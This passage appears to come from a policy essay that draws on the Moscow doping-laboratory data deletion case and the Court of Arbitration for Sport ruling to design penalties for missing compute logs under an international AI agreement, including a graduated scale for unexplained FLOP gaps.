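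A WADA team arrived in Moscow on 17 December but left without the data because the sides could not agree on access. That same day, someone at the laboratory set the database server's clock back to November 2015 and deleted at least 450 backups. Another command filled the disk's free space with zeros, which made traces of earlier deletions unrecoverable. The logs of these commands then disappeared.

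Between 1 and 9 January 2019 the laboratory lost another 19,982 files and folders. On 8 January someone set the server's clock back to May 2015 and replaced the database with an older version, which made it look as if that version had been there since then. Whoever reset the clock afterwards mixed up the day and the month and set it to 1 August 2019. WADA's experts were finally able to copy more than 23 terabytes of data between 10 and 17 January. On 16 January, while they were still copying, someone formatted a disk on a second server.

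WADA's review committee found that hundreds of likely positive results in the whistleblower's 2015 copy were missing from the 2019 one, as the Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) reports. Someone had removed some of them in 2016 or 2017, after the scheme first came to light. The experts also compared messages between laboratory staff and found that 25 were missing, ten were new and three had different content. In one of the three, a short note about handing something over had become a proposal to make samples look positive and collect money from athletes. The arbitrators concluded that the forgers wanted to frame the laboratory's former director, who had exposed the scheme. They didn't have to rely on the whistleblower's copy for this, because the experts had recovered a deleted table with the original wording from the laboratory's own system.

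RUSADA offered a defense that a data center might also use. The laboratory's system administrator admitted setting back the clock and deleting files and log entries, but described this as routine work to keep an unstable system running. The arbitrators rejected the explanation and found deliberate manipulation, even on a stricter standard of proof than the rules required.

Jiwani reports in *WADA bans Russia from major global competitions for four years* that WADA's executive committee voted unanimously on 9 December 2019 to impose four years of consequences on Russia. Russia could not host the Olympics or world championships or fly its flag at them, and its government officials could not attend. Russian athletes could compete only as neutrals, and only if they could show that they were not implicated in the non-compliance. RUSADA disputed the decision, which sent the case to the Court of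 Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne.

On 17 December 2020 the court confirmed that RUSADA was non-compliant but cut the period to two years. It kept most of the restrictions on officials, hosting and the flag. Athletes' uniforms could say "Russia" if the words "Neutral Athlete" were at least as prominent. The court also refused to make athletes prove that the manipulation had not affected them, partly because they might have had to search all 23 terabytes. It upheld a fine of at most $100,000 and ordered RUSADA to repay the $1.27 million that WADA had spent investigating the manipulation. WADA complained that the court had not fully explained the lighter consequences. RUSADA (2021) rejected the findings on manipulation but did not challenge the court's decision.

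### What the rules had fixed in advance

The rules had never fixed the period at four years, so the panel did not back away from an agreed consequence when it cut the period to two. For a first failure to meet a critical requirement, the standard ban on sitting on sports bodies' boards was one year, or until reinstatement if that took longer. The standard exclusion from events covered the next edition or, again, lasted until reinstatement. The rules allowed longer periods in serious cases, and WADA proposed four years only after it had found the deletions.

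The court cited the standard periods as one reason for choosing two years. It also noted that WADA wanted to cover just one summer and one winter Games. The pandemic had moved the Tokyo Olympics to 2021, so two years still covered both Tokyo and the 2022 Winter Games in Beijing.

The court did enforce what the rules stated firmly. RUSADA argued that it could not be liable for a laboratory that it did not control and that Russian investigators had sealed. The court held it strictly liable, reasoning that any government could otherwise avoid consequences by interfering from outside, which would leave the system "toothless". An AI agreement could likewise hold a state responsible for its operators' records, even if the state's own security service deleted them.

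If negotiators want violators to expect a minimum consequence, they should write it into the treaty. They should choose one that a panel will be willing to impose and that does not fall on people who had no part in deleting the records.

Some of the deletions predated WADA's warning, but the threat did not prevent another round, which began less than three months later. Perhaps the officials compared the standard consequences with what the full data would reveal and decided that deletion would do them less harm, as the formula would predict. They may equally have expected not to get caught. One case can't settle this, and it provides no evidence about governments that such threats did deter.

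Deletion also partly worked. TASS's *WADA* cites the review committee's view that the manipulation made it impossible to investigate 145 of 298 targeted athletes. But WADA's experts later recovered large amounts of the deleted data, according to SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned*, and Russia had handed over 2,262 stored samples in April 2019. The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026) reports that the investigation had led to 302 sanctions against 291 athletes by April 2026. In the formula's terms, r was much higher than the people deleting files can have hoped. An AI verifier would probably gain more from one independent copy of the job logs than from making penalties two years longer.

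### One gap under the four views

Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s has no job logs for 40 hours. At rated speed, it could have performed 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, which is above the 10²⁴ ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The table compares two versions. In the first, stored prompts and successful re-runs account for 60 percent of the chip time, leaving 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP unexplained. In the second, no evidence survives.

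| View | 60 percent explained | Nothing survives |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case figure | The verifier enters 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP in the accounts and closes the case, unless the gap could have extended a declared run past the ceiling | The verifier enters 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which shows only that a breach was possible |
| Presumed breach | The operator rebuts the presumption, with the same exception | The panel finds a breach |
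| Separate offense | The operator pays for 40 lost hours | The operator pays the same amount |
| Reason to investigate | The verifier inspects and probably clears the operator | The verifier finds nothing and has to leave the case open |

A violator would try to bring about the second version, so the choice of view matters most there. Suppose the fine for a missing record is 10 and an operator under investigation loses 5 in time and secrecy. A violator who destroys everything loses 10 under the third view or 5 under the fourth, both far below the 80 needed to deter deletion. The worst-case figure deters nobody until the agreement sets a consequence for exceeding the ceiling. Only the presumption, at 100, is severe enough, but an honest operator whose building burned down would also lose 100.

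If 60 percent of the chip time has an explanation, a presumption of breach would be pointless and even a large fine would be hard to justify. The agreement needs its severe consequence only for gaps that could still hide a forbidden run after the verifier has taken the surviving evidence into account.

### A graduated scale

An agreement can therefore combine the four views. The verifier starts with the worst-case figure for the gap, subtracts the part that independent evidence explains, and adds the rest to the country's other unexplained gaps from the past 12 months. The total determines how the case proceeds, as in this table. The costs are invented, and the budget is the national error budget from the earlier example.

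| Computation still unexplained | First response | Consequence if it stays unexplained | Cost to the operator's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the budget of 10²³ FLOP | Written report and a check for suspicious timing | None | 0 |
| Above the budget, but too little for a run above the ceiling | Focused investigation | A fine, and a year of extra meters and inspections | 10 |
| Enough for a run above the ceiling, counting any declared run it could have extended | Investigation with fixed deadlines, and chips off until logging works | Presumed breach and suspension of market access | At least 80 |

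The scale keeps the deterrent because a violator can't hide a run above the ceiling in a gap too small to contain it. Splitting the run among many gaps doesn't help if the verifier adds them up, although a patient violator could still spread the work over several years. Light treatment of small gaps therefore costs little in deterrence and saves honest operators a great deal. Suppose an operator again has two gaps a year and can explain 90 percent of them. If one gap in five is large enough for the middle row and one in 20 for the bottom row, its expected cost is

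2 × 0.1 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.05 × 80) = 1.2 a year,

compared with 16 when every unexplained gap costs 80.

The middle row must also satisfy the deletion condition, because its gaps could hide smaller breaches, such as a run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP without the required approval. If the penalty for such a breach, once proven, is 12 and full records would expose it 80 percent of the time, a party that keeps the records faces an expected penalty of 9.6, so a consequence of 10 for the gap is just enough to deter deletion. Gaps below the budget carry no penalty, so the agreement has to tolerate the risk of a few small unapproved runs.

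An operator that reports a gap within 24 hours could pay half the fine in the middle row, while one that conceals a gap would face the full worst-case figure, as proposed earlier. In the 40-hour example, the partly explained gap would fall in the middle row if the operator reported it promptly and in the bottom row if the operator concealed it.

The number of gaps should matter less than their size. A third gap at the same cluster within 12 months could move an operator from the top row to the middle one, because its logging is evidently unreliable, but it should not by itself lead to a presumption of breach. Proven deletion or forgery should carry consequences at least as severe as those for a proven breach, whatever the size of the gap.

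The panel would decide how much computation the evidence explains, and the scale would set a minimum consequence, which the panel could increase slightly. A panel that disliked the consequence in the scale's bottom row could still avoid it by accepting weak evidence, but it would have to publish its figure for the explained computation, which engineers on both sides could check.

Enforcement should not depend on the accused state's cooperation, or on the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. In the Moscow award, the Court of Arbitration for Sport had no power over Russian officials, so it required other sports bodies to refuse them accreditation. An AI agreement could likewise require its other members to suspend market access, which they can do on their own territory. A large economy could retaliate with its own restrictions, so members would need to decide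 before signing how much trade they were prepared to lose.
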